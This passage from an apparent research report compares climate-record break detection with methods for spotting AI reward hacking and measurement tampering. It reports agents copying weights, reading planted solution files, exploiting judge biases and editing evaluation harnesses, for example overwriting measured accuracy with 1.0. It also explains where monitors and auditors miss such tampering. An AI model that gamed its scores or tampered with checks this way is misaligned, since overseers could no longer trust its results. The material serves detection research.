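Chance adds to the problem because the test sets are small. An average SpecBench task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. If an honest program would pass 80% of each, and the results are independent, the gap between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 7 points. For the database task, with 15 visible tests and 11 hidden ones, the standard error is about 16 points.

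An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix, used a more distant reference. Agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and the reference was the speed of training a whole model with the new kernel. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster in isolation but training did not speed up. Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, but some were probably real speedups. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

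More thorough visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Hidden tests may also detect reward hacking less well than a direct reading of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie's finding that language-model judges detected it better than held-out tests did.

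### Several measurements of one outcome

When an outcome has no hidden tests and no single metric that a developer can trust, the developer can instead measure it in several ways and see whether the results agree. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a thought experiment about this, in which cameras watch a diamond in a vault. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still there, or because somebody has tampered with them.

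In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the thought experiment into a dataset of short Python programs. Each program starts with a list, the "vault", that contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

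In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and prints "Diamond". The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate one. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where all three measurements indicate a diamond and the vault does contain one.

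The dataset has two parts. In the trusted set, the programs are simple and the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted set contains harder programs, some with tampering, and the detector gets no information about which. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands what an agent is doing early in training but not later. Of the 20,000 untrusted training examples, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives. In 35%, all three measurements were negative, and in the remaining 15% they disagreed.

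Comparing the three measurements with one another would flag the 15% that disagreed, but none of the 2,000 fake positives, because in a fake positive all the measurements agree. Comparing weather stations would fail in the same way if they all changed thermometers on the same day. If an agent falsifies only two of the three measurements, a majority vote will wrongly reject the genuine one.

Roger and colleagues used the disagreements as training data. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text of each program. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed. Those measurements usually disagreed because something had interfered with some of them but not all. Finally, they applied the probe to examples in which every measurement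 was positive. They hoped that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of tampering that had partly failed.

They tested this probe and several other methods on four datasets. Each method's score was the probability that it rated a random real positive as more genuine than a random fake one, so guessing would score 50%. To estimate the highest achievable score, they trained another probe on the true answers, which a developer would not normally have.

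| Dataset | Question | How a fake positive arises | Result for the disagreement probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Code fakes all three measurements | Better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The AI deceives an auditor who makes three checks | Best method, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Other conditions lead to similar edits | Better than simple baselines, but well below the ceiling |
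| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | A wrong program passes every test | Worse than the simplest baselines |

According to the paper's main text, no method came close to the ceiling in the vault results, but according to a summary table, four did.

The probe depends on a model that can predict the measurements, and it probably failed on the function correctness dataset partly because the model predicted them poorly. Given one positive and one negative measurement, the model ranked them correctly about 77% of the time on that dataset, compared with 97% on the vault dataset. The method also depends on failed attempts at tampering, and Roger and colleagues point out that the text and function datasets contain no cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence. An agent that always falsified every measurement would also produce no such cases.

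These experiments used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the examples came from templates, existing collections or GPT-4, not from agents that had learned to tamper. Related research suggests that such methods may not transfer well between models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes attempts to detect unusual behaviour from a model's internal activity. On tasks other than arithmetic, detection worked much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although both had the same training. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

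A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about Redwood's work, raised the more basic objection that nobody can build measurements that are both robust and redundant for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Software is one of the easier cases, because a developer can run the program in many ways. It is much harder to find three independent measurements of whether strategic advice was good.

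Developers sometimes use several AI judges to score work of this kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what disagreement among the judges can reveal. In the simplest version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

score = true quality + c + u(j)

where c is an error that all the judges share and u(j) is judge j's own error. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes c along with the true quality, so disagreement reveals only the judges' separate errors. Averaging doesn't remove c either. With J judges, the error in the average has a variance of

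Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges reduces only the second term. If any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then J judges are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand to less than 1.7.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot identify their shared error, c. Climatologists have the same difficulty with a single temperature record. Separating c from the true quality requires an outside reference or a further assumption about the errors. During training, a judge that plays no part in the reward could serve as the outside reference, if its errors differ from those of the other judges.

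The outside reference has errors too. If it rates an answer too low, every judge will seem to have rated that answer too high, as if the judges shared an error. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges', such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. They estimate the judges' errors once against each reference and calculate the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The references' errors drop out on average because they are independent.

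Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes the shared error more harmful. Suppose an agent writes 100 equally good answers and submits the one with the highest average score. If the errors in the averages are independent and normally distributed, the submitted answer's score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations. The judges may agree closely on that score, because picking the highest average favours answers that all of them overrate.

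### Other agents on the same task

Other agents' scores are a weaker check than readings from neighbouring stations. Stations share a climate and most of their faults are local, so a difference between neighbours often points to a fault. Agents differ in skill, so their scores can differ without tampering, and similar scores don't rule it out because all the agents can exploit the same weakness in the test.

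Comparing agents' scores can show whose score changed, but not why. It can help rule out a change to the harness that affected every agent equally, but an attack that all the agents discover at the same time will also cancel out in the comparison.

Comparing records of agents' work reveals more reward hacks than examining each record separately. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 such records, covering 54 kinds of reward hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when given each record alone and 63% when given a group of records to compare. Detection improved with larger groups and also depended on the proportion of honest records in the group.

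That proportion matters for scores as well, because neighbour comparison assumes that most neighbours are sound. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how often 12 models cheat at text-based games. They surrounded each game with a mock file system and planted opportunities to cheat in it, such as a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, or a file that could change the opponent's instructions. Because they had planted these opportunities, a program could record every use without a judge. Each trial was three games in a row and counted as cheating if the model used an opportunity in any of them. The models cheated in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

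Phan and colleagues report much higher rates of cheating in CheatBench, which covers newer agents and more varied work. On visual tasks, such as working out where a photograph was taken, six of the nine agents cheated in at least 90% of attempts. On software repairs, three of the nine never cheated, and the highest rate was 68%. Both benchmarks show how often an agent's score would be an unreliable reference, though neither gives a tampering rate.

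Suppose a developer compares one agent with five others, each of which cheats independently. At the average cheating rate that Roth and colleagues found, most of the five would be cheating in about 4% of comparisons. At a rate of 70%, most would be cheating in about 84% of comparisons, and in those comparisons an honest agent would look like the faulty one.

Agents don't cheat independently, either. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder, so the references would be least reliable on the tasks where the suspect agent has most reason to cheat. In an extreme case from METR's results, agents had to make a training script run faster while producing almost the same model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that an agent can skip the training and copy the original model's weights, and that METR reported reward hacking in almost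 100% of runs on this task. An honest run would have looked abnormally slow beside the rest. Agents that can communicate may share even more faults.

Older models might make cleaner references. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than newer models did, and cheated less often when they found one. But older models are less capable, so they would miss many of the real improvements a newer agent makes. The same model can also behave very differently in another harness. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of attempts on average with its own company's harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one. A developer who measured an agent's honesty in one harness could not assume it would be a reliable reference in another.

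### Has anyone tried the climate methods on agents?

No published study appears to have run SNHT, the pairwise algorithm or any other climate homogenisation method on the scores of AI agents. The closest work compares scores without testing for breaks. METR used abnormally high scores as one sign of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests throughout each search. The gap persisted with more searching, and in several settings it grew.

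Some evidence suggests that cheating could produce the lasting changes these methods look for. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. An agent that starts each task without memory might not behave so consistently.

The SpecBench data would suit a first trial. Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs and have visible and hidden scores for successive steps, so subtracting one from the other gives a difference series. Researchers could run SNHT on each series and read the code on either side of every detected break. The exploits that Zhao and colleagues describe left the tests intact, so to measure how well SNHT detects tampering, researchers would also need to add runs in which an agent starts editing the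 visible tests at a known step.

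## Can the start of score gaming be dated from a training run?

In some runs, researchers can date the start of reward hacking to within a few training steps if they have a clean score to compare with the training score. Without one, a language model that searched the training logs came close in a small set of experiments. Developers who know when the hacking began can return to the last checkpoint before it.

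### A judge with a known weakness

To test methods of finding the onset, the step at which reward hacking begins, researchers need training runs in which they already know it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced such runs with a system called CHERRL. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, either to follow detailed instructions or to answer health questions. A larger model acted as judge and marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. A second judge looked for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus if it found it:

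training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. The four features were certain words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Each was used on two tasks, for eight runs in total.

In six runs the model learned to collect the bonus, and the training score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. On the health benchmark, the model that learned to praise its own answers ended at 36.1, below the 42.8 it had scored before training. A model trained without the bonus reached 47.4. In the other two runs the model never discovered the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature to begin with.

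Wang and colleagues measure the hacking with what they call the reward gap:

G(t) = average of (training score − clean score) over the answers at step t

This is a difference series with the clean score as the reference, so real improvements in the answers cancel out. They cancel more completely than in a comparison of two weather stations, because the training score includes the same clean score, errors included. The remaining gap is half the share of answers that earned the bonus. If 20% of the answers earn it, the gap is 0.10, regardless of their quality.

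Little noise remains, so a changepoint test would need values from only a few steps to detect the change. For example, if the model writes 200 answers at each step and the share with the feature rises from 10% to 20%, the gap rises by 0.05, while its random scatter is only about 0.01.

Developers of real systems don't know their judge's biases in advance, so they would have to use a separate judge or hidden tests as the reference, and the errors in those would not cancel. When two members of the team marked a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, about as large as the gap when 19% of answers earn the bonus. Averaging over many answers would remove random errors of this size, but not a consistent bias.

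### Choosing the date

Some answers contain the feature by chance from the beginning, so a gap above zero doesn't mark the onset. Wang and colleagues require the gap to reach a threshold and the feature to appear in a minimum share of the answers with the highest training scores. They measure that share with text-matching rules instead of the second judge, which makes it a partly independent check. They smooth both series over five steps.

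No pair of thresholds is obviously right, so 12 pairs are used. The thresholds for the gap are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus. The thresholds for the share of top answers are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each pair gives a date, the first step at which both thresholds are met. The most common date is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest dates form an interval around it.

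The table also includes the dates from two detectors, described below, that could not see the clean score.

| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Interval | Best agent-based detector | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | missed |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | missed |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
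| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

In four of the runs, the interval is at most 14 steps wide, so the choice of thresholds hardly matters. In the layout run, it is 142 steps wide. The layout was harder for the model to produce than the other three features. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the others. The share of answers with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the share rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

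A more powerful test would not narrow the interval for the layout run, because the behaviour changed over many steps. SNHT would tend to place the break near the middle of the rise. A developer who wants to restart from a clean checkpoint would need to go back at least to the early end of the interval, and preferably somewhat further, because by that point the model is already collecting the bonus on a fair share of its answers.

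Five members of the team also labelled 120 answers from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. All five chose the same label for 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every one. This suggests that people can recognise the features consistently, but it doesn't confirm the dates, because Wang and colleagues don't report whether the labels changed at the reference onsets.

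The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, and Wang and colleagues think they can explain why. They compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The odds of self-praise in a good answer were only a little over half those in a poor one, while the odds of a friendly closing were about equal. Training for quality would therefore have discouraged self-praise at first but had little effect on the closings. Across the six runs, features that were more common in good answers tended to have earlier onsets, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, the earliest hacks will often be those that most resemble real improvement.

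### Dating the onset without a clean score

Wang and colleagues also built a detector for the more realistic case in which nobody has a clean score. The detector is a language model with tools for reading answers, counting words, running programs and tracking hypotheses. For each answer, it receives the training step, prompt, text, training score and rubric. It isn't told which feature earned the bonus.

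In its successful searches, the detector first sampled answers from early, middle and late in the run and looked for a habit that had appeared between those points. In one run, it found that more and more answers ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask something else. It then measured the share of answers with the habit at several steps and searched more closely where that share began to rise.

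The best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The layout run accounts for 82 of them, though the detector's date for that run lay inside the interval. Counting only the distance to the nearest end of each interval, the total error is 11 steps. The same underlying model had a total error of 198 steps in Claude Code, the general-purpose coding agent. Most of the difference came from one run, so this is only weak evidence that the specialised procedure helps. Anthropic's own models in Claude Code were off by 269 to 420 steps.

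The step-by-step monitors used the same model but judged each step separately. They read three answers, and the reasoning behind them, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They missed all three health runs and were off by a total of 217 steps on the others. When they were also given the training score, they missed the same three runs, and their total error on the others rose to 300 steps. A friendly closing phrase looks normal in an answer about health, and becomes suspicious only when most answers contain it and few did before.

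However, the detector had advantages besides comparing steps. It processed about 16 times as much text as the monitors on the four runs where Wang and colleagues measured this, and the monitors sampled steps too far apart to give a precise date. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same amount of text.

One early trial with a different model separates the two effects somewhat better. That detector looked mainly at the first and last steps of the run that rewarded certain words in the instruction task. It correctly recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631, the last one, instead of step 116. Comparing the beginning with the end revealed a change, but dating it required looking at the steps in between. When the team limited the number of tool calls in later tests, the detector again dated the onset too late in several runs.

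We don't know how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues report its results for the six runs with hacking, but not for the two without. This omission matters because honest training also changes how a model writes, and a detector that searches for new habits will usually find some.

The experiments also used only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and one added bias per run, whereas a real judge may have several biases that a model learns to exploit at different times. The model changed only its own answers and the judge worked as designed, so the hacking was not measurement tampering. The reward gap should still apply to tampering, with the recomputed metric as the clean score. Searching the answers for new habits may work less well, since an agent can edit a test file without leaving a sign in the work it submits.

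### Repeated runs give different dates

The onset can vary a great deal between training runs with the same settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems in 325 runs, using environments with known loopholes. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. By that standard, the CHERRL layout run would have a much later onset than step 301, or perhaps none.

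Deng and colleagues ran ten repeats for each of eight sets of training conditions. When they used the median onset of five repeats to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average. The CHERRL onsets come from single runs, so the difference between steps 68 and 91 could easily be chance, but the difference between 68 and 478 is much too large for that.

Deng and colleagues also tried to predict the onset before training starts. For each programming problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it, or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts and adjusts the probabilities using rules fitted to ten real runs of a smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset for the larger model were wrong by 11% on average, less than half the error of predictions based on five real runs.

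The share of hacks before training predicted the onset poorly. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, and changing the learning rate or the order of the problems could shift the onset considerably. The simulator's predictions of the onset could help a changepoint test by leaving fewer dates to search, which lowers the critical value. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which the hacks have already been identified, so it can't predict the onset of a hack that nobody has recognised.

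### Looking for a change or for unusual outputs

Other statistical detectors flag either a change over time, as SNHT and CUSUM do, or unusual individual outputs.

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test for a change in rewards over time. They designed the test for a finished agent, such as one that controls a robot, whose rewards fall when conditions change. Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some moments are much noisier than others, so the test gives the noisier moments less weight. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both fall by 1. Their plain sum falls by about 0.2 of its standard deviation. If the second reward gets a hundredth of the weight of the first, the weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation. By the detectability rule, the plain sum would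 need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the fall.

To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor build artificial records by drawing whole episodes at random from the agent's normal past. They run the test on these records and set the threshold so that 5% of them cross it. Keeping each episode intact accounts for correlation within it. In simulated control tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. The new test detected every increase in the penalty for movement, while in one task a test on the average reward missed even a tripling of that penalty.

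The test is designed to detect falling rewards, whereas reward hacking makes them rise, but Greenberg and Mannor say it is easy to modify. Its assumption of a fixed agent is a bigger obstacle. An agent in training changes at every step, so the past rewards that serve as its baseline soon go out of date. The method seems better suited to a finished model that a company evaluates repeatedly.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva test for changes during training. In a second experiment, they changed the colours of the landmarks that one agent had to describe to the other. The average reward changed only slightly, but their detector raised an alarm after about 260 episodes. It had raised about eight false alarms before that. Because they made the change themselves, the result doesn't show that it would detect agents that start gaming their reward.

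*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six detectors, most of which look for unusual episodes. One flags unlikely sequences of actions, another flags scores far outside the normal range, and a third uses checksums and system calls to detect interference with the reward code. Only one of the six mainly tests for change. It tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true reward, and raises an alarm when this falls more than 0.5 below its level early in training. Like the reward gap, it requires a measure of the true outcome. The January 2026 revision of the paper is titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

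In the 2025 version, experts had labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21% contained hacking. The six detectors together found 82% of the hacks, and 78% of their alarms were correct. These figures imply that the detectors also flagged about 6% of the honest episodes. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in eight would be correct if 1% of episodes contained hacking. The detector for reward tampering was the weakest of the six.

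The test in Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also applies to single outputs, but it can produce a series over time. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns from human preferences and turns each response into a list of numbers. Before reinforcement learning begins, they collect responses from the starting model and calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists. For each later response s, they calculate

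d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

If each response had only one number, d² would be the square of that number's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, and only 1% of ordinary responses would exceed 6.6. With more numbers, the formula also accounts for correlations between them, and the cut-off is higher. Miao and colleagues flag every response above the 1% cut-off and track the flagged share through training. If nothing has changed, that share should stay at about 1%.

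In experiments with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, normal responses after training stayed close to the starting model's, while those that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay much further away. In principle, though, any new kind of response could be an outlier, including a better one. GPT-4's labels covered familiar faults such as excessive caution and repetition, so the experiments don't show how the test would handle a subtler hack. The separation also depended on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model were not a reliable sign of hacking. The test compares responses with those of the starting model, so it would treat any gaming that the starting model already did as normal.

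### Sudden or gradual?

Tests such as SNHT work best when hacking begins abruptly, and there is some evidence that it often does. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In five of the six CHERRL runs with hacking, the rewarded feature spread quickly within 100 steps of onset.

Shihab and colleagues report nearly the opposite, classifying 67% of cases as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent. These percentages are hard to rely on because experts labelled only about a seventh of the episodes, and for the rest the team counted an episode as hacking if at least three of its own detectors agreed. The gradual cases are also supposed to develop over more than 200 episodes, but the study ran 75 combinations of environment and algorithm ten times each, which works out to about 20 episodes per run. Perhaps the team analysed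 a sample from longer runs.

Part of the disagreement may come from the unit of time. Shihab and colleagues call an onset sudden when it takes 10 to 20 episodes. The runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 257 attempts per training step, so a change that took 200 attempts could fit within a single step. Plotting one score per step would then make a gradual rise across attempts look like a sudden jump.

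## What do logs and records of changes add?

Developers can learn from a log when something changed, which lets a statistical test detect a smaller jump. Sometimes they can also see exactly what an agent did. Climatologists get the first benefit from weather station histories, although most of the breaks they detect in their data have no recorded cause. Computers can record every file an AI agent opens and every line it edits, so an agent's history could be far more complete, provided the agent can't alter it.

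### Testing one date instead of all of them

Suppose a log shows that an agent first edited the evaluation script just after checkpoint 20 of 40. Developers can then calculate SNHT's T for that date alone. To be significant at the 5% level, T has to reach only about 3.8, roughly half the 8.15 needed when searching all 39 dates. The lower threshold is 1.96² because, if nothing changed, T at a date chosen in advance behaves roughly like the square of a standard normal variable, and a standard normal variable lies more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time.

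In the running example, the noise was about 8 percentage points. A search would detect a jump only if it measured at least about 8 points, while a test at the known date would need only about 5. If the true jump were 8 points, the known-date test would detect it about 87% of the time, and the search only a little over half the time.

Knowing the date of a change also helps near the end of a record, where searches over possible dates do badly. If only four checkpoints follow a jump the size of the noise, a test at the known date has close to a 50% chance of detecting it, while a search will usually miss it.

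The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of suspicious dates grows. A simple way to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% is to divide that 5% among the dates. With five dates, each test then runs at the 1% level and needs a T of roughly 6.5. With ten, it needs roughly 7.5, which is not much below the threshold for a full search. If an agent edits its scoring code between every pair of checkpoints, the developers have no useful date to test. They also have to choose the dates before looking at the scores, because someone who sees a jump and then finds a log entry next to it has in effect searched the whole record.

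### How climatologists use station histories

Menne and Williams designed the pairwise algorithm to search for breaks first and then consult the station history. The history can correct the date of a break the search found. It can also add a break the search missed, because a documented move may have shifted the readings too little to pass the search's stricter test. The algorithm then estimates and checks the size of the jump at each documented date, as it does for any other break.

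Accurate dates also make it easier to tell a step from a trend. Menne and Williams simulated 420,000 difference series whose only artificial changes were steps. When the BIC check had the true dates, it selected a steps-only model for 96% of the series. When the algorithm had to find the dates itself, the check did so for only 79%, because small steps the algorithm missed looked like part of a trend.

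Most of the world's station histories are missing from the databases that climatologists use. Chan and colleagues analysed almost 28,000 stations, and only about 10,000 had any documented event that might have caused a break. More than 99% of those were in the United States or its affiliated islands. The American histories look uneven too. The recorded rate of station moves and instrument changes rose from about 2% of stations per year in 1900–1950 to 8% after 1980, while the rate of detected breaks stayed at 4–5%. Observers may have moved fewer stations in the early decades or written down fewer of the moves.

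### Most detected breaks have no recorded cause

NOAA reruns the pairwise algorithm on its global dataset almost every day, using no station histories outside the United States. O'Neill, Connolly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, collected the histories of 847 European stations and compared them with the breaks the algorithm found in 1,812 successive versions of the current dataset. Only 3% of the breaks matched a documented event to the month, 19% fell within a year of one, and 67% had no documented event within three years.

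The algorithm also found different breaks from one run to the next. Almost two-thirds of the breaks appeared in no more than a quarter of the runs, and only 16% appeared in more than three-quarters. At Cheb in the Czech Republic, the algorithm found 18 different breaks over 1,770 runs. Seven appeared in fewer than 5% of the runs, and two appeared in every run. One of those two, in April 1955, coincided with a documented change of instruments, but the other, in May 2010, had no recorded cause.

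O'Neill and colleagues conclude that many of the adjustments may be spurious. NOAA does not appear to have published a direct reply, and the journal's three referees asked only for minor changes to the paper. But there are good reasons to doubt that the unmatched breaks are mostly false. The histories are incomplete, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, and some give only the year of an event. In the comparison of American stations with NOAA's better thermometers, described earlier, the algorithm's corrections also brought station trends closer to the truth.

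A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches chance would produce. If a station has three documented events in a century, about 6% of randomly placed breaks will fall within a year of one of them. By that rough standard, 19% is better than chance, but the 5–6% that O'Neill and colleagues report for Ukraine may not be.

Chan and colleagues made this comparison properly, mostly on American stations. They shuffled the dates of each station's documented events 500 times and counted how often the shuffled dates fell within a year of a detected break. The real dates of station moves matched a break 15 percentage points more often than the shuffled dates did, and those of instrument changes 11 points more often. For less explicit signs of a change, such as a new entry in the location data, the difference was only 1 to 4 points. The algorithms are therefore detecting some real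 events, but more than 90% of the breaks they found worldwide had no recorded move or instrument change to explain them.

The changes from run to run are harder to justify. They would occur if many breaks were so close to the detection threshold that another month of data or a different set of neighbours could add or remove them. Developers could guard against this by repeating a test with slightly different references and trusting only the breaks that persist. In the European data, 28% of the breaks that appeared in over 95% of runs had a documented event within a year, compared with 14% of those that appeared in 5% or fewer.

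The algorithm also missed some well-documented changes. At Valentia Observatory in Ireland, it missed major station moves in 1892 and 2001 in all five versions of the dataset that members of the team had first examined. Parallel measurements showed that the 2001 move had lowered the readings by 0.3 °C.

### Logs of what an agent did

A weather station's history usually records that something changed, and climatologists have to estimate the effect, but an agent's records can contain the change itself. File-access logs list the files a program read or wrote, tracked code changes preserve the old and new versions of each edited line, and tool-call records contain the commands the agent ran and their output. Developers can also store a hash of an important file, a short code calculated from its contents, and check later whether the file still produces the same hash.

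Atinafu used several of these records in experiments on agents that build machine-learning models. The harness applied the agent's edits itself and kept a copy of them. It also checked the hash of the evaluation script and labelled each file the training program opened as training, validation, test or leaked data. In every episode where the harness denied access to the held-out data, the log recorded the scripted attacker's attempt to read it.

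The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but the control agent made no edits, so those episodes did not test whether the detectors would flag legitimate ones. An agent that repaired a real bug in the evaluation script would also change the script's hash, and Atinafu counts any edit to that script as an attempt to tamper. A changed hash shows that the file changed, but someone has to read the edit to find out what it did.

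The log could also miss files opened by a separate program that the agent's code started, because it ran inside the same process as that code. It recorded no attempts by the two ordinary agents to read held-out data, but they may have read the data through such a program. Checking the hash of one script has a similar weakness, because an agent could alter a configuration file or software library that the script depends on. Atinafu suggests recording file access at the operating-system level, which would catch reads by any program.

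### Can an AI auditor recognise a bad edit?

Some agents improve themselves by repeatedly rewriting their own harness. In each iteration, the system changes the harness, tries it on a set of tasks, and decides whether to keep the change. One iteration can alter many files, so a person would struggle to read them all. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested whether language models could review the changes instead. They illustrate the problem with a mostly harmless change that includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it.

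Their term "harness tampering" includes measurement tampering as well as reading data without permission, attributing a result to the wrong version of the agent, and leaving out required tests. They classify each case by the part of the process it affects (running, evaluating, selecting, recording, or passing information to later iterations) and by which of seven obligations it breaks. Like the definition used in this report, theirs doesn't depend on the agent's intention.

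Nobody knows for certain which edits in real runs are tampering, so the team planted some. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each. Both edits in a pair belonged at the same place in the code and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor couldn't identify the bad edits by their style alone.

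The auditors received the complete change and the original version of every file it modified. They had to judge particular lines in the first test and find the bad lines themselves in the second. The table shows the results for five of the ten auditors.

| Auditor | Correct judgements of marked lines | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
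| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Random guessing would get about half of the judgements in the first test right. A simple classifier based on words in the code did little better, which suggests that the bad edits are hard to identify by their vocabulary. The trained Qwen model found almost as much tampering as the best auditors, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

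Auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong. When they had to find the edits themselves, the best auditor on each question identified the affected part of the process in 53% of cases and the broken obligation in 61%. Missed edits counted as errors. A developer could use such an auditor to decide which edits to read, but would be unwise to rely on its description of them.

### Tampering findings in real runs

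Wang, Zhang and Shao then audited the published records of five systems. They chose Luna because it cost about 3% as much as Sol in the second test. Four of the systems improve their own agents or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, does research. It doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the final best agent |
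|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 85% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 74% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 30% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These percentages measure how often Luna reported tampering. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some of the real tampering is probably missing from the table. It also flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. If it flagged ordinary harmless edits at the same rate, it would report at least one false finding in about 48% of innocent changes that contain ten edits.

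The true figure could be lower, because the planted edits closely resembled tampering and ordinary edits may be easier to recognize as legitimate. AFlow's results also show that Luna doesn't flag every change it reads, although AFlow's changes may be smaller. The team inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the rates in the table are not corrected for its errors. The base-rate problem described for score tests applies here too.

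These are also not rates of measurement tampering. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, but in ADAS and ScientistOne the most common problems were in the code that runs the agent. Nearly half of the findings in AFlow concerned provenance, meaning that a result or file was labeled with the wrong source or version.

The best evidence of lasting damage comes from tracing the ancestors of each system's best agent. In HyperAgents and DGM, edits from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. These systems favour versions that score well, so an edit that inflates the score makes its version more likely to survive. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated little, and some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry. ADAS's published records don't show which version descended from which, so nobody can trace how long its edits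 lasted.

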